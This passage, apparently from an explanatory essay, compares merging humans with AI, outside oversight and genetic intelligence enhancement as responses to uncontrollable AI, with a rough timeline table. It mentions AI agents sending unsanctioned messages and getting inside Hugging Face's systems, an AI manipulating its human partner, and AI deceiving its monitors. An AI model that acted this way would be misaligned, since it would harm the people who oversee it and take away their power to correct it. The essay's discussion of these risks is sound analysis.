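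An advocate of merging can agree about the mistake and still want the surgery, just as a town that shouldn't have been built on a flood plain still needs a wall. This is reasonable if nobody can slow AI down or change its direction, but brain surgery for billions of people doesn't look easier than doing that. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, and OpenAI says it delayed some of its training runs after the July incident. One company's delay is far from a worldwide agreement, but it shows that developers can slow down when they are worried enough.

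### Making people clever enough

People could also become more intelligent without connecting to an AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that current methods would produce a superintelligence that nobody could control, and that governments should stop anyone from building one. They suggest using the time this would gain to make some people intelligent enough to solve alignment. Yudkowsky wants researchers who can tell when their own plan won't work, because they may get only one attempt at a superintelligence.

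This plan avoids some of the worst problems with merging. Enhanced researchers would only need to solve one problem, so they wouldn't have to keep pace with AI forever. Ruth and her colleagues could stay as they are, and nobody would have a machine with its own aims connected to their brain.

In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen compares methods including brain interfaces and changes to the genes of adult brain cells. He thinks genetic methods used before birth are the most promising. Thousands of genetic variants affect intelligence, nearly all of them very slightly, so a large effect would require combining many in one embryo. Choosing among the embryos that parents already have achieves little. In 2019 Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated that picking the one with the highest genetic score out of ten would raise IQ by about 2.5 points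 on average. Nobody has shown that the more powerful techniques are safe in people.

Greater human intelligence might not be enough either. Many of the people building dangerous AI are already extremely clever, and more people like them might build it sooner. niplav also worries that superintelligent humans could become "drunk with power" or be unable to cope with what they discovered. Children born for this purpose might prefer to do something else, such as play the cello, and nobody would have a right to stop them.

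If the enhanced researchers found a solution, ordinary people would have to decide whether to trust it. This resembles the problem of overseeing a superior AI, but it should be easier with humans, who think in familiar ways and have to live with the results. Checking an answer can also be easier than finding it, as it often is in mathematics.

### What would be ready first?

A reply in the online discussion *why not to solve alignment by making superintelligent humans* says the general view is that human enhancement is relatively safe, so it would be good to have before advanced AI, but relatively difficult, so it probably won't come first. Implants have a similar problem. The *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* notes that hardware has historically advanced more slowly than software, and that invasive devices take long and expensive development. The first unsanctioned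 message in OpenAI's timeline dates from 12 May, and the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems two months later, which is less time than a clinical trial can take to recruit its patients.

This rough model uses invented numbers. AI that nobody can control is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 20 years. Implants good enough for merging take 15 years to develop. Enhanced researchers take 25 years, because the technique takes five years to develop and the enhanced children take 20 to grow up.

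| How long people hold AI back | Chance that the implants come first | Chance that the researchers come first |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 25% | 0% |
| 10 years | 75% | 25% |
| 20 years | 100% | 75% |

Enhancement could come much sooner if Benson-Tilsen's other methods worked on adults. Implants that took 25 years would do no better than the children. But with either technology, most of the improvement comes from holding AI back, so both depend on outside control, as Pugnet's timetable does. The workshop's participants recognised that slowing AI would give neurotechnology more time, but that the financial incentives all work against slowing it.

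People could pursue all these approaches at once, but oversight is the only one they can use on today's AI systems. The approaches also differ in how much people could undo if things went wrong.

| Approach | What it assumes | How it could fail | Could people reverse the failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging with AI | An AI that is safe to connect to a brain exists before a dangerous one does, and people keep their values and control after joining it | The AI manipulates its human partner or works around her, and she may go on approving | Perhaps early on, by removing the device; probably not after gradual replacement, or once she no longer wants to |
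| Outside oversight | People, with help from other AI systems, can notice bad behaviour and stop it in time | Developers miss the warnings, or the AI deceives its monitors | Usually, while people can still shut the AI down; not once a superintelligence can prevent them |
| Human enhancement without AI | People hold AI back for long enough, and the enhanced researchers choose to work on alignment and succeed | AI arrives first, or enhanced people speed it up or seize power | People can end the programme, but they can't undo changes made before someone's birth or take back what enhanced people have built |
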